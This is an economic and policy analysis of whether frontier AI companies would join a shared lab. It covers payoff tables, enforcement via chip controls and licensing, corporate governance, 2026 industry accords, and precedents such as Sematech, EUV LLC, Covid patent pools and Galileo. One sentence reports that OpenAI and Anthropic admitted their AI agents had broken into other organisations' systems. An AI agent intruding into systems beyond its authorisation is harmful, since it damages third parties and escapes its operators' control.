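If all three stay out, each gets 100. If all three join, each gets 110, because they share costs and race less. If two join and one stays out, the outsider gets 150 and the members get 80 each, because the members have slowed down and spent money on the joint project, and the outsider has taken some of their customers. A company that joins alone has nobody to share with, so everyone still gets 100.

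The table gives the result for one of the companies. The last column subtracts a penalty of 45 from any company that stays out.

| What the other two do | It joins | It stays out | It stays out and pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both join | 110 | 150 | 105 |
| One joins | 80 | 100 | 55 |
| Neither joins | 100 | 100 | 55 |

Without the penalty, a company does better by staying out if at least one of the other two joins, and no worse if neither does. All three can work this out, so they all stay out and get 100 each, although they could have had 110.

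A partnership of two wouldn't last either, because a member that left would go from 80 back to 100. The outsider gets 150 only while both members stay. Belfield's right to withdraw could therefore encourage the outsider to join. If it believes the members would soon leave, it can expect about 100 in the long run from staying out, which is less than the 110 from joining. Locking the members in would make staying out more attractive, because the outsider could then count on 150.

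The penalty has to exceed 40 because a lone outsider gets 150 and would get 110 by joining. With a penalty of 45, the outsider keeps only 105 and would rather join. If the penalty applies from the first day to every company that stays out, joining is best whatever the others do. If it applies only once two companies have joined, the second company to join still drops from 100 to 80 unless the third follows, so the companies may all wait for each other.

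A minimum participation clause solves the problem without a penalty. With this clause, the agreement takes effect only once a named set of parties has joined, in this case all three companies. Suppose two have signed. If the third refuses, there is no partnership, so it gets 100 instead of 150. If it signs, it gets 110. Signing can't make a company worse off, because if another company refuses, the one that signed is bound to nothing and still gets 100.

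Altman attached a condition of this kind to his July offer of OpenAI shares.

The clause's weakness is that each named company can stop the whole project and may charge for its signature. In the example, joining raises the total from 300 to 330. The last company to sign could demand 130 for itself and leave the others with 100 each, which is no worse than having no agreement. A similar rule has kept the treaty banning nuclear tests from coming into force since it opened for signature in 1996, because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it never have. A company that nobody thought to name could also stay outside the agreement.

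### Who could make staying out expensive

The invented numbers illustrate the scale of the problem but aren't an estimate. If 100 stood for OpenAI's $1.4 trillion, the penalty would have to be more than $560 billion. Fines are far smaller. EU law lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. A fine of 3% of the total for those nine months would be about $1 billion. Only stopping a company from training or selling its models is likely to be a large enough penalty.

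Licensing could force companies to join. A national regulator would have to approve each very large training run, and could refuse companies outside the partnership. Belfield compares such approval with the permission needed for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, though he proposes it for safety, not to force companies into a joint project. For most frontier developers, the regulator would have to be American. MacAskill's proposed ban on training outside the partnership is the strictest form of the idea, and would need a similar regulator in every member country.

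Belfield relies most on controlling the supply of chips. He suggests that governments let a company collect huge numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. An international agreement would then allow exports of the chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI properly. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the other countries in the supply chain would enforce it through export licences. In one respect, this should be easier than controlling nuclear equipment, because there are fewer manufacturers. Belfield counts only one to three for many steps in making AI chips, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the nuclear suppliers' list.

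But a developer doesn't have to own the chips it uses. Anthropic rents many of its chips from a competitor, so the rule would have to cover companies that rent out compute. Belfield describes one possible check, in which an auditor sends coded queries to randomly chosen chips without learning anything about the work they are doing. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

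A treaty could exclude companies that don't join from the members' markets, public contracts or liability protection. Each member state would enforce the terms through its own regulators and purchasing offices. Middle powers could try this without the United States, but they would need very large markets. In the example, exclusion would have to reduce the outsider's 150 by more than a quarter. The middle powers' own hospitals and manufacturers would also lose access to whatever the outsider sold, which might be the best model available.

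A minimum participation clause needs much less enforcement before it takes effect, because someone only has to count the signatures. Companies aren't normally parties to treaties, so governments would probably need a separate contract naming the companies. Once the partnership started, it would need a penalty for leaving, or a rule that ended the agreement if a named company left.

### Shareholders and directors

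Anthropic registered its shares for sale on 26 October 2026, and Mint expected it to go public as soon as the week before Thanksgiving (*The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*). The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) show who would have to agree to a partnership. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. The seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Public investors get one vote for each ordinary share, and big business partners such as suppliers mostly get none.

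Outside investors therefore couldn't block a partnership that the founders and the board wanted. A merger of the kind in Altman's "Demis plan" would normally need approval from both the board and the shareholders, while a contract to lend staff or compute to a common organisation would usually need only the board's. Mowshowitz believes the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

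These arrangements may not last as long as a treaty would. If the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, International Business Times reported. Governments negotiating a 20-year partnership would want to know who controls the company after that.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety and defend the decision. Directors of an ordinary company also have considerable freedom, but they would have to explain how joining a partnership eventually helped shareholders. Neither duty requires a company to join. Delaware law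 lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors over how they balance these interests, so the legal pressure is likely to come from people who want more profit.

Investors can also object by selling their shares. If the share price fell when the company announced a partnership, its staff's pay would shrink and the company would raise less from each new share. A company with about $800 billion of compute to pay for can't ignore that, however many votes its founders have. Investors who backed a plan to race ahead with AI-built AI might also complain that the company had changed the plan. The company would find it easier to agree on a partnership first and then sell shares, with the terms in the prospectus.

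OpenAI faces similar pressure. Its new corporate structure made a share sale possible, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* predicted that a sale would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders.

A stock market listing could, however, make it easier for governments to buy shares, because they could pay a public price instead of negotiating the value of a private company. Everyone could also see from the share price roughly how much investors thought a partnership was costing them.

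### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to join someone else's project even if it might have done better alone. The promise addresses the danger that the last stage of AGI development becomes a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

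OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, and Desmarais concluded that the company will no longer step aside. But the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the full pledge on 24 June, so the company hadn't formally withdrawn it by then. In the new principles, OpenAI does say it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is closer to a partnership than the original pledge but commits the company to less.

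The pledge would be difficult to use in any case. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and was careful enough, and people disagree widely about how near AGI is. The charter also isn't a contract with the rival. And the pledge applies only when someone else is ahead, when OpenAI would have the least to lose by no longer competing.

OpenAI's charter would do little for a shared lab that was just starting. EFAI won't be close to AGI in its first years, so the charter wouldn't require OpenAI to help it. The rival most likely to meet the charter's condition is Google or Anthropic. Altman's October remark to staff about not losing ground to rivals doesn't breach the charter, but it hardly suggests that the company is preparing to stop competing.

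### The White House accord

Agreements that companies have signed are better evidence than an untested pledge. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to assess the same controls, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to set common standards. But they have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so one company's clean report may mean less than another's.

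The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now, a company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

Meta and Nvidia signed this accord but oppose the standards authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want to set up. This may be because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own arrangements, whereas the authority would give those three competitors a head start in writing the rules.

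### The Paris call

On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants for talks that ended in the "Paris call" on AI safety. The companies promised more openness than they had in Washington. They agreed to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a way of shutting them down. Governments offered a small version of the liability inducement by promising to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This is meant to protect victims and give companies legal certainty, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

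The signatories also want a common framework for testing, a public collection of results that aren't too sensitive to publish, and better warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so the strictness of the duty can vary by country. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties.

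The six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but their governments weren't listed as signatories that day. BetaKit pointed out that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Others can still join the call.

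OpenAI and Anthropic signed without waiting for Google. In the three-company example, members lose 20 each when a strong rival stays outside, so these two must have expected to lose very little from the promises, or hoped to gain some goodwill.

### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission comes closer to a joint project, because companies contribute resources as well as promises. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and a month later 24 organisations signed agreements with the department. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia among them, but not Meta. The department said that anything made for the mission would work with different companies' technology, which limits how far one supplier can lock the government in.

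The agreements required little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's agreement as a memorandum to "explore opportunities" for further work together.

The larger commitments came on 8 October 2026, when 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion to a consortium that supports the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, described the consortium as a hub for collaboration on challenges the government has identified. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, Anthropic and Google $150 million each, and six others $50 million to $100 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

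These are in-kind contributions, meaning compute, equipment, data or staff time instead of cash. The White House didn't say how long the companies have to deliver them or how their value was calculated, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. If the companies used their list prices, the contributions cost them less than the stated value. OpenAI's $200 million is about one seven-thousandth of the valuation it was seeking, and Anthropic's $150 million is about a day and a half of its future fees to SpaceXAI.

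By late November the consortium had about 70 members and industry had committed $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, but Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said it was still short of money. Both houses of Congress had rejected a request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. Because Congress votes on the money every year, a company can't be sure that Washington will keep a promise to buy compute or models for ten years.

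Japan has also joined the mission as its first international partner, under a $1 billion agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. But the aim is to use AI for research in fields such as energy and health, and the developers still train their frontier models separately.

### How much more a shared lab would require

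The table shows which leading companies took part in each arrangement. The Paris column gives the original signatories of 9 November.

| Company | White House accord | Paris call | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | $200m pledge |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | $150m pledge |
| Google | Signed | Not signed | $150m pledge |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not signed | $1bn pledge |
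| xAI | Signed | Not signed | Memorandum, no pledge in October |
| Microsoft | Not signed | Signed | Memorandum, no pledge in October |
| Meta | Signed | Not signed | Neither |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed | Neither |

Nearly all frontier companies will cooperate with governments in some form. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in every partnership covered here. They had more reason than most to look responsible, because both were preparing to sell shares and had recently admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic also made its pledge to the Genesis Mission only seven months after the administration had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

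None of this involved the costs that make a shared lab difficult:

| | White House accord | Paris call | Genesis Mission | Shared lab that trains a joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and weights | Stay with the company | Stay with the company, which reports known risks | Stay with the company | Members pool at least some of them |
| Compute | None | None | Credits the company chooses to give | A large, regular contribution |
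| Staff | An internal checking team | Help for outside evaluators | Some technical help | Leading researchers, probably full time |
| Pace of training and release | The company decides | The company decides, within national standards | The company decides | Members decide together |
| Profits | Stay with the company | Stay with the company | Stay with the company | Members share them by contract |
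| Consequence of leaving | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Perhaps less goodwill in Washington | Needs a real penalty, or an end to the agreement |

Brundage's matching steps, which start at 1% of a company's compute, would better test what companies are willing to do. For Anthropic, 1% of its commitments is about $8 billion, more than 50 times what it pledged to the Genesis Mission. For OpenAI, 1% of Stargate's planned investment is $5 billion, or 25 times its pledge. No company has offered that much.

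## When companies joined earlier public-private ventures, and what they shared

In 1987, 14 American chip makers took something like Brundage's first step when they agreed to pay about 1% of their sales into a joint project. They also sent engineers. Since then, companies in several industries have accepted some joint ventures with governments and refused others. These cases show what companies were willing to share and what they held back, though there are too few to prove a rule.

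### Sematech and its members

In the early 1980s Japanese companies rapidly gained share in the chip market, and the US Defense Department worried about depending on foreign suppliers. Intel, IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments and ten other American companies responded by founding Sematech, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to improve how they manufactured chips.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes Sematech's terms. The Defense Department could give it up to $100 million a year, just under half of its budget. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent Sematech about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months.

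The members kept their businesses separate. Sematech didn't design or sell chips, and each company could spend as much as it liked on private research. An Intel engineer might therefore help an AMD engineer run a machine better without revealing what Intel planned to make on it.

At first, members also got the results before anyone else. Equipment makers that developed a product with Sematech's help had to wait a year before selling it to outsiders, and for two years Sematech licensed its knowledge only to members. Outsiders and equipment makers objected strongly to the one-year rule, and Sematech suspended it in late 1991. It also dropped the two-year rule. Members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. Foreign-owned companies couldn't join, and Sematech turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988.

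### From joint production technology to suppliers

Sematech originally planned to develop complete production methods. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, gives a schedule of circuits with details 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) wide in 1989, 0.5 in 1991 and 0.35 in 1993. Sematech bought machines, experimented with them on its own production lines and passed what it learned to its members.

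Around 1990 it began paying equipment makers to develop better machines instead. These projects took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Rivals probably found this easier to agree on, because a better machine helps all of them and no company has to explain how it uses the machine.

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had stopped developing processes for advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies. According to press reports, AT&T gave notice in 1994 that it might leave too.

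Executives at smaller chip makers, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they couldn't afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year. Because of the minimum fee, a company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of its sales to join, while one with $5 billion in sales paid only 0.3%. Even if the smaller companies had joined, they might have had little influence over the research.

The companies that stayed in Sematech were mostly satisfied. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. Members also started buying more American equipment. In July 1992 GAO found Sematech on schedule to show by the end of the year that it could make advanced chips using only American machines. But Sematech and several members thought this would only bring the United States level with Japan.

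Sematech's effect on the American recovery is hard to isolate because the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) praised the consortium but said it was uncertain whether anyone could repeat its success elsewhere.

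### Did members do more research, or less?

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations for why companies joined. Under the first, which they call "commitment", members joined to pay for research that none of them would have funded alone, because competitors could have used the results for free. This would have raised members' total research spending, and there would have been a good case for a subsidy. Under the second, "sharing", members joined to avoid repeating one another's experiments. This would have lowered their total spending, and they would have had reason to cooperate without public money.

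The study uses data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American companies whose main business was chips. Six were Sematech members. Sematech's other eight members, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, were mainly in other businesses. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales in companies inside and outside the consortium. They adjusted for lasting differences between companies, good and bad years in the industry, and each company's age and spending the year before.

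Sematech membership was associated with a fall in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, with 1.4 points taken as typical. The six members sold $20.7 billion worth of chips in 1991, so a 1.4-point fall comes to about $300 million a year, including what they paid to Sematech. This supports the sharing explanation.

Their model also shows how cheaply joint research can pay for itself. Suppose 14 equal companies each contribute 1% of their sales and the government doubles the total. The consortium then spends 28% of one member's sales. Let θ be the value to that member of a dollar of joint research, compared with a dollar of its own. It can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and know as much as before, so after paying its dues it saves:

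(28θ − 1)% of sales

A saving of 1.4% means that θ was about 0.09. Joint research could be worth less than a tenth as much to each company as its own research and still be a good deal, because 14 companies used the same results and the government paid half the cost.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, while the average outside the consortium rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The study uses outsiders' spending to estimate what members would have spent without Sematech. If outsiders spent more because Sematech existed, perhaps to keep up with it, the method would wrongly count that extra spending as a saving by members.

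Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from outsiders in ways the data don't show. Irwin and Klenow tried to correct for this by using company size to predict membership, but size was too weak a predictor to help. When they asked all 14 current and former members, only five answered. Three said their total research spending hadn't changed, and two said it had fallen. The results on productivity were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

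A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the effect on research spending small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, because each of the four main estimates is more than two and a half times its standard error. Leaving out Intel also didn't change the finding, although six companies is still a very small sample.

The members' behaviour is another reason for caution about the estimate. When the Defense Department planned to cut its funding, 10 of the 12 remaining members refused to pay more, Tech Monitor reported. At $15 million each, the six companies could have paid at most $90 million a year in dues, so a net saving of $300 million would have been an excellent return. They should have been happy to replace the government's share. The members who refused may have been bargaining with Congress, or most members may have gained less than the estimate suggests. In 1994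 Sematech announced that it would stop relying on the Defense Department's money by 1997, and it was still operating ten years later.

### EUV LLC and the machine chip makers needed

Chip makers print circuits on silicon with light, and finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. In the mid-1990s the industry expected to need a new kind of printing machine by 2005. One candidate used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass both absorb, so the machine would need a vacuum and almost perfect mirrors. Three US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, were researching it. Then the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, stopped funding the programme.

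VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024) describes how Intel first paid to keep the researchers together, then led a consortium, EUV LLC, to finance them properly. Motorola and AMD joined at the start in 1997. The companies committed $250 million over three years and covered all of the laboratories' costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). Other American companies could join for at least $5 million. Micron, IBM and the German company Infineon later joined, and the members authorised up to $65 million more when they extended the agreement to 2005, as Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* reported. The companies paid the government because its laboratories had the experts, whereas at Sematech the government had paid companies to cooperate.

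Intel paid because it saw no other way to keep making better chips. Its research director, John Carruthers, concluded that the company had to bet a billion dollars on an industry-wide project. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, pounded the table in anger at this, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, but gave in because co-founder Gordon Moore saw no alternative. Moore then publicly invited competitors to join. Intel didn't want to make the machines itself, and an equipment maker was unlikely to finish such an expensive one for a single customer, so it made sense for Intel to help its rivals get the same machine.

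The companies shared the cost of a tool and kept their chip designs to themselves. Companies in partnerships like this normally get a non-exclusive licence to the inventions, but EUV LLC's members got full ownership and first claim on the machines, according to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*. The Department of Energy could still use the inventions for defence free of charge. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) explains that the department's standard contract for such projects also lets it force a company to license an invention to others in exceptional circumstances, such as a health emergency or a broken agreement.

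### Why ASML got in and Nikon didn't

The consortium owned the inventions but needed someone to turn them into a product. In January 1998 it was negotiating licences with several equipment makers, including Nikon of Japan, which had about half the world market, while American companies had less than 10%.

Supporters of a deal with Nikon argued that the chip makers had paid for the work and should be able to choose the best supplier. Critics replied that taxpayers had funded the early research and that Nikon might use it to drive the last American competitors out of business. The law allowed foreign partners, but it required the laboratories to prefer companies that would manufacture in the United States and to consider whether a foreign company's government let Americans join similar projects.

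MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (2024) reported that the US government had put a "net U.S. benefit" clause in the agreement and refused to let Nikon or its Japanese rival Canon take part. Many Americans feared Japanese competition. The members didn't want to depend on Silicon Valley Group, the one established equipment maker already in the consortium, which had only about 5% of the market. Europe seemed less threatening, so they turned to ASML, a Dutch company that the American and Japanese chip industries both regarded as neutral. ASML signed a contract in June 1999.

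According to VerWey, ASML promised in return to build a factory in the United States comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55% of the components of its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what a parallel European research programme had learned. Hacker describes a narrower commitment, in which ASML would build a research centre and buy 55% of components from American suppliers only for the machines it sold in the United States. He adds that nobody enforced the sourcing promise, and that ASML now spends 80% of its supplier budget in Europe and the Middle East.

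The research went well, and in 2001 the laboratories finished a full-scale prototype. That year ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American company making such machines. But turning the prototype into a reliable product took far longer and cost far more than planned. By some estimates, the industry had invested more than $20 billion in EUV by 2014, so the consortium's first $250 million was little more than 1% of the total. ASML ran short of cash in 2012 and sold 23% of itself to its three biggest customers. Intel committed $4 billion to the programme, and Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC committed $1 billion each.

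Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, and ASML has been the only supplier since. The former head of EUV LLC wrote that the consortium had failed to foresee that the US government would keep out Japanese equipment makers, and that their exclusion prevented real competition. He is probably right in part, but Nikon and Canon had their own government-backed EUV programme, and both had spent heavily on rival technologies that failed.

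Intel got the machine it had wanted but gained little lead over its competitors. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products with EUV-made chips in 2019. ASML (2026) announced that Intel has since begun using its newest EUV machines in large-scale production. All the chip makers now depend on one supplier, ASML. In 2001 ASML and Nikon quoted $15 million to $20 million for a machine, and by 2023 ASML reportedly charged $350 million.

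*National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (2000) had already concluded that the agreement was better designed than earlier ones but showed how hard it is to serve political and economic goals together. The American government wanted the technology to benefit American manufacturers. The chip makers wanted a good machine from anyone who could deliver it, and they got one.

### Covid-19 pills and vaccines

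Sematech and EUV LLC let companies cooperate on something they bought or used, but the Covid-19 pandemic raised the question of whether companies would share something they sold. In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool with the support of about 30 countries. They asked companies to voluntarily share their patents, data and manufacturing know-how, preferably for use everywhere in the world. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea nonsense and dangerous.

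None of the leading vaccine makers joined the pool. Its first licence, in November 2021, came from Spain's national research council and covered an antibody test. The US National Institutes of Health contributed 11 technologies in 2022. In August 2023, three months after the WHO declared the emergency over, Medigen of Taiwan became the first company to license a finished vaccine through the pool.

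Meanwhile, Merck and Pfizer licensed their antiviral pills through the Medicines Patent Pool. Unitaid, an international health fund, had set up this body in 2010 to get cheap HIV drugs to poorer countries. It negotiates with the company that owns a drug and then licenses generic manufacturers to make it. It was also the WHO pool's partner for negotiating licences, so the difference can't have been the negotiator. The terms were very different, though:

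| | WHO technology pool | Merck's molnupiravir | Pfizer's nirmatrelvir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2020 | October 2021 | November 2021 |
| Territory | Preferably worldwide | 105 low- and middle-income countries | 95 countries with about 53% of the world's people |
| Royalties | Agreed case by case | None during the emergency | None during the emergency, or ever in the poorest countries; elsewhere 5% or 10% afterwards |
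| Contents | Patents, data and know-how | One drug | One drug |

Territory mattered most in Pfizer's licence for its Covid pill. Pfizer would have earned little in most of the licensed countries anyway, and it kept the rich ones, along with several large middle-income markets such as Brazil and China. The pill brought in almost $19 billion in 2022. A worldwide licence would have put most of that at risk, and no ordinary royalty could have made up for it. The US government paid Pfizer about $530 per course, while generic manufacturers later agreed to charge poorer countries $25 or less, so a 5% royalty would have earned Pfizer at most $1.25 per generic course.

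Sharing a vaccine also required passing on more know-how than sharing a pill did. A pill is a fairly simple chemical that an experienced generic company can learn to make once it has permission and some technical data. A vaccine maker would have to send engineers to teach other companies its production methods. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it didn't teach anyone its process. Scientists at Afrigen in South Africa used public information to make a small laboratory batch of a similar vaccine in early 2022, but had no approved product when demand collapsed.

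Moderna had the most to lose from sharing its methods. Its Covid-19 vaccine was the only product it sold, with $17.7 billion in sales in 2021, and it hoped to use the same methods to make vaccines against other diseases. A competitor that learned those methods could have done the same.

Companies also wanted to choose their partners. AstraZeneca taught other manufacturers to make its vaccine, including the Serum Institute of India, which produced it in huge quantities. But AstraZeneca negotiated each deal itself, so it decided who learned the process and where they could sell. The Merck and Pfizer licences gave those companies similar control through territorial limits.

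Even these licences had a limited effect. The WHO did not approve the first generic version of Pfizer's drug until December 2022, a year after American patients started taking the original.

### Galileo and the risk nobody wanted

Galileo is Europe's satellite-navigation system, an alternative to the American GPS. The European Union and the European Space Agency were to pay to design and test it. A private company was then to run it for about 20 years under a concession, a contract that lets a company operate a public service and keep the revenue. In return, the company would pay roughly two-thirds of the cost of putting up the 30 satellites, then estimated at a little over €2 billion.

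Two groups of companies bid. In 2005 the public body running the competition let them merge into one group of eight companies, including EADS, Thales, Alcatel, Finmeccanica and Inmarsat. The public body then had only one bidder to negotiate with, and the companies knew this. They then argued among themselves about who would do which work, while governments argued about where to put the control centres.

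The companies and the public side couldn't agree on who should bear three risks. The companies doubted that customers would pay enough, because GPS was free and Galileo's basic signal would be free too. They didn't want to be responsible for faults in a design that the European Space Agency had chosen. They also feared unlimited claims for damages if, for example, a wrong signal caused a plane crash. The public side wanted private money largely because the companies providing it would promise to take over such risks. If it had to keep them all, it would have little reason to offer a 20-year concession.

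Ministers gave the group until May 2007 to set up a joint company and make progress. It missed the deadline, and the EU ended the negotiations the following month. Taxpayers then paid for the whole system. Governments agreed on €3.4 billion from the EU budget for 2007 to 2013, some of it from unspent farm money, and several billion more followed. Galileo began offering its first services in December 2016, about eight years later than planned.

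The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2009 that the partnership had been badly prepared and that the public negotiators had an unrealistic task. The companies had refused to take the risk on Galileo's revenue, but they were still willing to build it for payment. In January 2010, a contract for system support went to Thales Alenia Space, a joint venture of two companies from the failed group.

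### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

In the successful ventures, companies shared things outside their main source of profit. Chip makers shared knowledge about machines and kept their chip designs. Pfizer gave up markets where it would have earned little. Moderna, which had only one product, kept its methods private. A shared frontier lab would need OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over the methods behind their main product, which is roughly what the WHO asked of Moderna. A competitor could use those methods for the next model as well. Google would risk less because it earns most of its money from advertising, although it also needs good models to protect that business.

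Some parts of AI development look more like Sematech's machines. Every developer needs secure chips and datacentres, and tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Few customers choose a model because of its developer's bioweapons tests. Frontier companies might share this work fairly readily, so Brundage's decision to put security and safety first also looks commercially sensible.

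Future customers could also finance a shared lab, as the members of EUV LLC did for the machine they wanted to buy. Carmakers, banks and hospital groups buy frontier models, so they could pool money for one without giving away their own products. They might even prefer this to depending on a few American suppliers. But EUV LLC could hire the researchers it needed from existing government laboratories, while the equivalent AI researchers mostly work for the suppliers whose prices these customers would like to avoid.

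Pfizer's solution of sharing in some countries and selling in others would be hard for AI companies to copy. Customs officers can stop a shipment of cheap pills, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can send them across a border in hours. A company could instead keep the weights and offer poorer countries cheap access over the internet, but it would have to know where its users were, which Anthropic couldn't reliably tell in June 2026. It could still license by customer, such as named health ministries, and check each one before giving it access.

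The companies that cooperated also faced a common threat that none could handle alone. Chip makers feared Japanese competition in the 1980s and the limits of existing light sources for printing chips in the 1990s. Leading AI companies have no equivalent commercial problem, since they can still raise money and improve their models separately. They may share a safety problem, because an accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. American companies might also unite against a strong Chinese competitor, which would give them a reason to join an American or allied project but would be a poor basis for a global one.

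Frontier AI also has far fewer developers than Sematech had chip makers, so each company would get less joint research for every dollar it contributed. In Irwin and Klenow's model, 14 members with a matching subsidy broke even if a dollar of joint research was worth just under 4 cents of their own research. Three AI companies with no subsidy would need it to be worth at least 33 cents to each of them, or 17 cents if governments matched their contributions. Even with matching, they would have to find joint research nearly five times as useful as Sematech's members had to. That is possible, because the companies know different things and now spend a lot on repeating each other's work, but they would have to share their more valuable methods.

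Sematech limited what a company could lose by capping dues and letting members leave after two years' notice. An AI company could negotiate the same limits on the money and compute it contributed, but it couldn't take back secrets it had already shared.

Finally, companies accepted costs they could estimate and refused open-ended ones. A shared lab that had to fund itself by selling its models would have Galileo's revenue problem, because developers already publish models that anyone can use for free. It would also have a worse version of the liability problem. Governments would probably have to take on both risks, at least at the start, and pay companies fixed fees for training runs, staff or compute. MacAskill's plan to hire companies as contractors is close to this. Galileo suggests that companies would sign such contracts, but the aerospace companies, unlike AI developers, had no competing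 business of their own to give up.

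## Whether a partnership would entrench the leading companies

Many of the terms that might persuade OpenAI or Google to join a partnership would also help protect them from competitors. Critics worry that such deals could entrench incumbents, the companies that already lead a market. A newcomer to frontier AI already needs billions of dollars for chips, so the leaders might keep their position without government help. A partnership would entrench them only if it made them harder to displace than they are now.

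### How it could happen

A partnership's first members usually choose its early research topics. If the largest developers chose the topics, they could direct public money towards work they would have paid for anyway, such as making huge models cheaper to run. They might neglect research on methods that need fewer chips, which would help smaller competitors more. An outsider could check for this by comparing the topics with the companies' earlier plans and, if the partnership published its rejected proposals, by reading those.

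Membership terms can also keep small companies out, as Sematech's minimum fee did. Lending 20 engineers is easy for Google but could stop all other work at a start-up with 60. Observers can detect this problem by looking at what share of its revenue or staff each company must contribute, and which companies decline to join.

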